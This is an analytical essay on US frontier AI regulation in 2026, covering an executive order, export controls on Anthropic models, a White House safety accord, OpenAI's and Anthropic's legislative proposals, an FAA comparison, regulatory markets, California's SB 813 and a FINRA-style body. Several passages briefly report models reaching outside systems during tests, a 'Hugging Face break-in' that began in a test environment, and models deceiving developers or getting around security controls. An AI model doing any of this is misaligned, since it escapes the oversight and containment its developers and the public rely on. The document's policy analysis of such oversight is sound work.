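The June restrictions controlled who could use a model, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta later disclosed that models had reached outside systems during the companies' own tests. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

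*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check again. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

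The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that a law might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks took it to mean that the companies accepted responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The day after the signing, Google withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave it first to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). GPT-5.6 had followed the same sequence. Because outsiders haven't seen the framework, they can't easily tell whether a company is following it or just being cautious.

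The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force. By 31 December each signatory will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a board review by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Illinois law will require a yearly audit from 2028.

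In October, the White House's AI task force began a 120-day term, which runs to mid-February, and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

### How this compares with a licence

The six questions get different answers for each of the government's three actions in June.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Export controls on Anthropic | Preview of GPT-5.6 |
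|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Models above a classified level of cyber capability | Two model families from one company | One model family |
| What must the developer show? | Nothing, but it may give the government access | No published standard | No published standard, though CAISI ran tests |
| Who decides? | The NSA director on coverage, the developer on release | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI in law, with officials approving early customers |
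| What follows release? | No provision | The controls themselves came after release | No announced duties |
| How are changes handled? | No provision | No published rule | No published rule |
| How is permission withdrawn? | There is none to withdraw | Commerce imposes a licence requirement by letter | There is none, but export controls remain possible |

The accord partly fills the gap after release because its controls and audits would continue while a model is in use, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release.

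Together these measures had the most important feature of a licensing regime, because a company could not safely launch a model until officials were satisfied. Anthropic even faced an actual licence requirement. But most of the procedure that normally surrounds a licence was missing. A 2024 Senate bill, S.5616, would also have let the Commerce Department block releases on national security grounds.

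S.5616 would have scored every model against a standard rubric. In June, neither company had a published test to pass, and the order's benchmark is classified. The test questions have to stay secret, but the government could still publish the rules that determine which models are covered and what happens next.

Under the bill, a blocked developer would also get an explanation and an appeal, both with deadlines. Anthropic got a letter that cited legal grounds, but the government gave the public no reasons. OpenAI could only say that it hoped for a broad release in "the coming weeks".

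OpenAI, which co-operated, would have found it hardest to appeal. It had received a request, and the White House denied having decided anything, so a court would probably have found nothing to overturn. The export controls were a formal decision that someone could challenge in court, although 18 days is very little time for a lawsuit.

The government also treated the two companies differently. Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, while OpenAI negotiated before its launch. Timing may explain some of the difference, because officials heard of the problem with Anthropic's safeguards only after release, but nobody can tell how much without published criteria.

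### The danger of favouritism

Critics soon called the arrangement licensing without law. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Fortune it was "a backdoor licensing regime" built from powers meant for other purposes. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers based on their spending, called it an informal regime with no consistent rules.

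The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries most about how a president might use such a power. The government could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one. It could delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics. These cases are hypothetical, but an unpublished process would make them very hard to detect.

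The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some people therefore suspected that the export controls were a punishment. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were reacting to capability instead. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

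Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that incentives alone can also make a voluntary scheme compulsory, without anyone abusing it. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking the government. A developer that stays away may also lose business, because the government helps to choose the first customers. Companies could instead ignore the framework because nothing forces them to join, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

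### The case for speed and flexibility

The administration denies that it runs a licensing regime. In its order, it promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and to make the country's computer systems more secure while companies keep innovating. A staggered release fits that aim because it gives intelligence agencies time to look for threats before hostile governments get the model, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* explained. Defenders can also use the model to fix software flaws before attackers can use it to find them.

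The best argument for this approach is its speed. Anthropic disabled its models on the day Lutnick wrote to it, whereas Congress had passed neither of the Senate's bills on frontier models. Officials could also relax the controls as they learned more, first for selected partners and then for everyone.

The order's benchmark is also more flexible than a compute threshold. It measures what a model can do, so it could catch a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But it measures only cyber capabilities and would miss a model that was dangerous because of its capabilities in biology.

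But the government acted quickly by using a power poorly suited to the task. Lutnick wanted to keep two models from foreign spies, but his action also cut off American hospitals and software companies. A law written for AI could let officials order narrower measures, such as switching off a model's cyber functions or fixing a particular safeguard.

### What a statute would add

People who wanted mandatory review concluded that Congress should act. Hawley welcomed the June order but told Roll Call that he would go further and pass his own bill. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic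 to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Just Security's analysis gives the practical reason that, unless the government adopts broader safety rules, Commerce may have no tool except private, one-off letters.

The events of June are good evidence that a government can stop a model within a day if the developer runs it on its own servers, but much weaker evidence of how a formal licence would work. CAISI finished its extra tests of GPT-5.6 in under two weeks, which is encouraging, but OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, and cabinet-level officials were focused on a single product. An agency that had to review every frontier model and its updates would probably be slower.

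Opponents of licensing can't fairly treat the secrecy and unequal treatment as typical of it, because a licensing law would normally provide published criteria, reasons for decisions and a way to appeal. No one knows whether the restrictions prevented an attack. The government has not published its findings, and both companies' models reached the public within weeks.

A new law would not automatically end the informal system. The Commerce Department would keep its export powers, and officials could still ask for favours that a company would be afraid to refuse. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses. One House bill would let the government restrict models only through orders under the new statute.

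## The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law while the government was improvising its control over their models. OpenAI's blueprint came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. Anthropic's framework followed on 10 June, two days before the export control letter that took its newest models off the market. Both companies want outsiders to test the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen if a model does badly.

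### Who decides on a release

OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. Under its blueprint, CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments", and developers "should remain responsible for deployment decisions".

Anthropic's proposal goes further but is less definite. It calls for "a way to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and gives legislators "a range of options" for doing so. Under one option, the responsible agency could obtain a remedy "only by initiating a lawsuit".

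Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published the same day. He wrote that frontier models should face testing and auditing as aircraft do, and that any model that falls short should have its release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Axios described his plan as a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. That description fits the essay better than the framework, which suggests governments could begin with a lighter approach and revisit it later.

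| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | The "most capable" models, with no threshold given | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and pass a revenue or spending test |
| What must the developer show? | It must submit to an evaluation, with no pass mark | Its own tests and risk assessments, with an independent review |
| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer, unless an agency or court intervenes |
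| What follows release? | Yearly audits, periodic technical assessments and incident reports | Risk reports every six months, independent reviews and incident reports |
| How are changes handled? | Thresholds for a new evaluation, still to be written | A new system card for a materially more dangerous model |
| How is permission withdrawn? | There is none to withdraw | In extreme cases, an order to restrict a released model |

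### An evaluation without a veto

OpenAI proposes that Congress first make CAISI a permanent body with its own funding, access to classified computers, and freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. The evaluations would become compulsory only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI does not specify who would decide that CAISI was ready.

CAISI would then examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, but it could release the model even if CAISI had advised against it.

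Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and argued that CAISI would in practice be a well-funded red team with a disclosure rule, not really a gate. Khan thinks that disclosure, together with liability for severe harm, would work for most of what the blueprint covers, but not for a biological weapon or a loss of control, because a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo either.

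Publishing an official warning would still have some effect. A developer that ignored one would find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident, and business customers might hesitate to use its model. The government would also have evidence if it wanted to use another power, such as export controls. As Khan concedes, the design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, which matters more after the events of June.

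OpenAI's proposal adds one commercial penalty, a ban on federal agencies using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that wanted government customers would therefore have a reason to wait for CAISI to finish its evaluation. But the ban depends only on whether a model has been evaluated, so it would not stop agencies from using one that did very badly.

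After release, private organisations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds. These would cover the company's security, its internal deployments, and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They would help fill a gap in the pre-release evaluation, which doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

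Khan doubts the assessments mainly because there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. CAISI would have to develop one with the developers' help and use measurements that the developers supply. The companies would then have a lot of influence over what counts as dangerous, regardless of the statute's wording. Khan also questions the need for private assessors. Governments usually use them when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers.

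### What happens when CAISI runs late

The blueprint calls for a statutory deadline. If CAISI misses it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. How much this weakens the evaluation depends on how often CAISI is late.

OpenAI does not specify the deadline in days. Suppose it is 45 days, and CAISI has two teams, each of which needs all 45 days to review a model. A model then gets a full review only if a team is free on the day the developer submits it, and the two teams together can complete about 16 reviews a year.

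With 12 evenly spaced releases a year, a model arrives every 30 days and a team is always free to review it. With 24 releases, one arrives every 15 days. The first two models occupy both teams, so no team is free to review the third, and the fourth arrives just as the first review ends. Every third model, or 8 of the 24, goes unreviewed.

Developers do not space their releases evenly, however. If models arrive at random times, the share that finds both teams busy is given by a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone lines:

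(a²/2) / (1 + a + a²/2)

Here a is the number of releases a year multiplied by 45/365. It comes to about 1.48 for 12 releases and 2.96 for 24.

| Releases a year | Unreviewed if evenly spaced | Unreviewed if at random times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 31% |
| 24 | 33% | 53% |

So even when CAISI nominally has enough staff to review every model, nearly a third could go unreviewed because they arrive while it is busy. Companies also tend to launch models close together, as xAI and OpenAI did with Grok 4 and GPT-5, and a developer with doubts about its model would have a reason to submit it while CAISI was reviewing a rival's.

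Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, an extension would help a great deal at 12 releases a year, because a model could wait for the next free team. At 24 releases it would mostly postpone the problem, since two teams cannot do more than 16 reviews a year. CAISI would need six teams to bring the unreviewed share down to about 5 per cent if the 24 models arrived at random times.

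The 45-day assumption may be pessimistic. If reviews went as fast as CAISI's extra tests of GPT-5.6, two teams could complete about 50 a year, though few reviews would get as much attention from senior officials as those tests did. Khan uses the roughly $100 million a year implied by a draft House bill as a guide to CAISI's likely budget, and thinks hiring experts would be the hardest part of spending it.

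OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting a deadline, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up a model indefinitely without having to justify a refusal. But if the agency missed the deadline, the model could be released anyway, and the public would bear the consequences of the delay. A law could instead allow automatic release only for models that resemble ones CAISI has already reviewed, and make a developer wait if its model was clearly more capable.

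### Anthropic's four grounds

Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that had raised billions but sold nothing yet. Small developers would be exempt no matter how dangerous their models were, although Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

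Covered developers would test their models for the same four risks that determine when a new system card is due, including biological weapons and automated research. At least every six months, they would publish a risk report on all the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Each report would have to include enough reasoning for a reader to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk using only public information.

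Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review of the report, including whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the overall assessment. This is more open than OpenAI's plan, under which the technical assessors' findings go to CAISI.

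The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, and the framework does not require it to finish before a model is released. This is a weakness, because a model released just after one report might be in use for more than six months before an outsider publishes an assessment of it. By then, open-weight models might have caught up with it.

Under one set of options, a government agency would read all these documents and could act if it found one of four violations:

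1. The developer had not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, require it to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several limits on this power. The agency might have to go through a court, with temporary orders allowed if a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, which would rule out the unexplained differences in how officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

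The first three grounds are well chosen because they are mostly questions of fact. An official can establish that an evaluator had only three days with a model, and need not prove that the model is dangerous. This avoids some of the difficulty that defeats drug-style approval, where nobody knows what evidence of safety would be enough. The grounds also give a developer a good reason to co-operate with its evaluator.

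The fourth ground is weaker. Another of Anthropic's safeguards, "cabined discretion", would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Suppose a model helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack a month after the developer and an independent evaluator had both reported that the risk was acceptable. The developer would have complied with every duty, and the agency would have no ground for action until the developer or an evaluator changed its assessment. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident, the developer would have to report it within 15 days, but such an incident is not one of the four grounds.

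Both companies also define those incidents narrowly. OpenAI's blueprint covers incidents "involving deployed models". Anthropic's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither definition clearly covers the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment and, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody.

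### How well the aviation comparison holds

Amodei wrote that "we should model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration". The FAA's main approval is the type certificate, which covers an aircraft's design. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which safety rules apply, including special conditions for unusual features. The manufacturer then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets each rule. Airlines cannot carry passengers in the aircraft until the FAA has approved it.

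Anthropic's framework has no such step. A developer would publish a system card when it released a model, and the agency could intervene if it later found a violation. The nearest equivalent is the ban on further deployments, which could stop a developer's next model if the developer had mishandled earlier ones.

The framework is closer to what the FAA does after certification. When the agency finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or to change how crews fly it. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers could often carry out such an order faster than an airline, because a single change reaches every user at once.

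The FAA also relies heavily on the companies it regulates. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check and approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to do everything itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system while the 737 MAX was being certified, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

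The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made it about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds. The inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told investigators they had not known. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 as an amendment to a design it had first certified in 1967.

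A House committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, and that the pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

The FAA's power to issue orders did not make up for these failures. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to such a fault, and Boeing began work on new software. That December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other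 regulators had acted.

The independent evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would be better placed than Boeing's employees to raise concerns, because they would not work for the developer and could publish what they found troubling. The framework would also penalise false statements and protect whistleblowers. But an evaluator can only complain about information it knows is missing. The FAA's engineers did not ask about the stronger version of MCAS because they had not heard of it, and an evaluator that reads only what a developer chooses to give it could easily be in the same position.

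The second failure is harder to guard against. The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft after the first crash, and its own analysis pointed to more accidents, but it judged that a warning to pilots was enough for the time being. Under "cabined discretion", the agency could not have grounded the fleet until Boeing or a hired evaluator had reported a significant risk. If Congress wants an FAA for AI, it should let the agency act on evidence from incidents, subject to quick court review.

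Congress kept delegation after the crashes but tightened the rules. In December 2020 it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, gave the FAA more control over which employees may represent the agency, and created penalties for managers who pressure those employees. An AI law could start with similar rules.

### What the companies stand to gain

The proposed rules would apply to both companies and their competitors. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

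The charge is not very persuasive against Anthropic's thresholds, which no small start-up would reach. It is harder to assess against OpenAI's plan, because OpenAI promises not to burden small developers but sets no threshold. Khan compares the evaluation to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and points out that nobody has specified where it would stand or who would pay.

OpenAI's clearest gain would be relief from state law, because it wants Congress to override state rules on the frontier risks covered by the federal framework once that framework is in place. Khan worries that Congress would pass this part first because it is the easiest to write, leaving companies under neither the state nor the federal regime for years while CAISI developed its tests. Anthropic's framework opposes overriding state law unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the one it proposes.

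OpenAI also wants legal certainty for developers that share safety information with each other. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Sharing details of an attack would do little harm, but the same protection could let competitors agree on when to release models and how cautious to be.

Anthropic had other reasons to want attention in June. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the company, then valued at $965 billion, had just filed confidentially to go public. It also reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how powerful they are. A centre at Fudan University in China read Amodei's essay as partly a message to investors about Anthropic's early start on compliance. But investors might not welcome a proposal that could take the company's main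 product off the market, and Mythos's hacking abilities also worried officials who had no stake in the share sale.

Some outsiders judged the proposals on their content. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought OpenAI's text far exceeded expectations, though much would depend on the details. Judging the proposals this way seems right, since a self-interested company can still propose a good rule. Its interests are mainly useful for deciding which details to check, such as OpenAI's automatic release and Anthropic's limits on what the agency may consider.

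Both companies have since changed their positions, in opposite directions. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer used *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) to call for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the rules he proposed included "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The notice would fill the gap in the June blueprint's reporting duty. The gates would be a larger change if someone other than the developer could block deployment.

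A week later, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that the government, "not AI companies", must set binding standards. OpenAI had conceded this principle in June, when it wrote that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. But its blueprint would let the company make the most important decision, whether to release a model.

Anthropic's position later narrowed. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, had called for a power "beyond what exists in current law" to block models. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than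 $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that a judge in Washington would decide.

Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft bill as representing the June framework, but the two use the word "imminent" differently. Under the framework, the agency could get a temporary order before a court had ruled if a catastrophe were imminent. Under the draft bill, the government could not block a model at all unless a catastrophe were imminent. That would exclude many of the cases that worry regulators most. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen may be very dangerous for months before anyone is about to use it, and by the time the risk is imminent, the would-be attacker may already have the instructions.

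*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and attributed this to the company's business interests. Anthropic could reply that a high bar would protect every developer from the kind of treatment Anthropic received in June. That is a good argument for requiring evidence and a quick hearing, but a legislator can require both without requiring the danger to be imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

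## Licensed private regulators: regulatory markets and a FINRA for AI

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that private organisations do most of the regulating. The government would license these organisations, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, developers would hire independent evaluators, but an agency or a court would decide whether to act on the findings. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They first published their proposal in December 2019, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, and similar schemes have since reached California's legislature and Congress.

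### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark think neither governments nor companies can regulate AI well alone. Officials struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry bodies have the expertise, but they end up making value judgments that elected governments should make. For example, one international standard on bias in AI gives engineers a set of statistical measures for a question that courts usually decide using evidence and case law.

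Their market would divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. The government licenses several in each field.
3. Every developer must sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services. It can choose among them and switch later.
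4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the developer and penalises violations. The government authorises it to collect fines.
5. The government audits the results, for example by checking random samples or trying to break into products that a regulator oversees. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that does badly.

The government therefore licenses the private regulator. A developer needs a contract with a licensed regulator instead of a permit, and the government supervises the developer mainly through that regulator.

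Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that protection. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will attract investment in new ways of regulating, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. They doubt that governments would build such tools themselves.

For frontier models, they sketch a market in red-teaming companies. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, including those with open-weight models, must have a contract with a licensed red-teamer. A group of experts would license only companies whose testing could justify "high confidence" that attackers without state backing could not use a model to get better at producing listed biological weapons. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their criteria as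 they learned more.

The experts would judge only a handful of testing companies, so they would have fewer decisions to make than an agency that approved every model. But they would still have to know what good evidence of safety looks like, the problem *Certified Safe* could not solve.

The final audit is also much harder for catastrophic risks than for car accidents. Self-driving cars have enough minor crashes for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's. Suppose a careless AI regulator's clients would together cause one catastrophe every 20 years on average. They would have about a 78 per cent chance of causing none in the first five years, so the government would probably renew the regulator's licence on the basis of a perfect record. It would have to judge the regulator by test results instead, which are weaker evidence.

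Private regulators may also have too few customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field must be large enough to support several regulators, and that the government may have to limit each one's market share. With about five frontier developers, a private regulator might have two clients and lose half its income if one left. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on their work, expects AI agents to let small teams do far more, which might let a small regulator survive. It would still depend on very few clients.

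### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

A private regulator that looks harder for problems has higher costs, and its clients may not welcome the scrutiny. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory in *Both eyes open* to study how a government could make thorough inspection profitable.

In their model, each regulator first chooses whether to invest in good inspection. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely, which is slower. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and others do so only when their regulator is thorough. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers.

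The model compares two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" pays them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays them by default but takes the money back if they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. In the main example, thorough inspection costs 1 unit and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, cheap inspection costs nothing extra and catches none, and the payment is 1.2 units. These figures give the following profits:

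| How the companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, cheap regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, cheap regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row shows why bounties fail. A thorough regulator deters its clients from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then gives up thorough inspection, and its clients become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, the regulator is paid for deterring them. If cheap inspection catches nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of thorough inspection.

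Vigilant incentives do not work perfectly either. Once companies are safe out of habit, a regulator that spends little on inspection earns 1.2 units and a thorough one only 0.2. Regulators then cut back until some companies notice and start taking risks again. In the simulations, many, but not all, regulators became thorough where society needed them to be. Bova and colleagues also warn that stricter inspection can slow down companies when the risks are too low to justify it.

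The model matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out what critics of regulatory markets worry about most, which is companies shopping around for a lenient regulator. It also assumes 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than there are at the AI frontier. And the government can take its money back from a regulator only if it finds out what the regulator missed, so Hadfield and Clark's market still requires the government to employ its own inspectors and learn about AI.

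### California's SB 813

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the Attorney General would have licensed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. An applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers, handling dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and deciding which updates to a model require a new certificate. Licences would last three years, but the Attorney General could revoke one earlier if, for example, a certified model caused significant harm.

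Certification would have been voluntary, and its attraction for developers was protection from lawsuits. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the taxi company or the developer.

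The committee also feared that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. The Attorney General could not change an applicant's plan and might lack the expertise to judge it. Each certifier would audit its own independence. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

Business groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "heightened care" and objected to keeping industry out of the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies did not need immunity because they could already tell a court that they had followed good standards.

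McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The presumption offered developers much less protection, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

The bill kept getting narrower. A June 2026 version would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

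Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It has neither the commission nor the presumption (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028 a state agency must write criteria for designating expert auditors, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs), but nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit against a developer, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys wanted.

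California therefore accredits inspectors but does not require inspections, while Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 but has no comparable accreditation system. A developer could perhaps use a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit, which would give the new designation some practical use. But California's law as signed has lost most of what makes a regulatory market work, because the state neither sets outcomes for AI developers nor requires them to buy oversight.

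### Hassabis's single standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of private regulator. He wants one standards body, led by the United States, for all frontier developers. Independent technical experts would sit on its board, the industry would pay for it, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would develop tests with government agencies and the national laboratories.

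Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, participation would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry down if needed.

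The later stage would be an approval gate if a model had to pass the tests. If a developer only had to have its model tested, the scheme would be closer to OpenAI's blueprint, where a model can do badly on the tests and still go on sale.

| | Regulatory market | SB 813 as introduced | SB 813 as signed | Hassabis's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Competing licensed regulators | Certifiers licensed by the Attorney General | Auditors, some with a state designation | One national body |
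| Who picks the inspector? | The developer | The developer | The developer | No choice |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer | The industry |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No | Not at first |
| What does taking part bring? | Compliance with the law | Protection from most lawsuits | Evidence for a court to weigh | Eventually, access to the US market |

A single body would stop developers from choosing a lenient regulator. It would also remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods, and if the industry captured it, there would be no rival regulator to expose the capture.

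### How FINRA works, and where the comparison strains

Hassabis compared his proposed body to FINRA, the private regulator that most American securities brokers must join. FINRA gets its funding mainly from fees from its more than 3,000 member firms, and it can fine, suspend or expel them.

FINRA's power comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of its rules and can review its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that could block releases would probably need a government agency ready to review its decisions within days.

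FINRA decides whether a firm may do business and then supervises its conduct. Hassabis's body would test each model, whereas FINRA does not test each share before a broker sells it. FINRA's examiners can also compare a broker's conduct with detailed rules and years of trading records. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that a certificate soon goes out of date when the system keeps changing.

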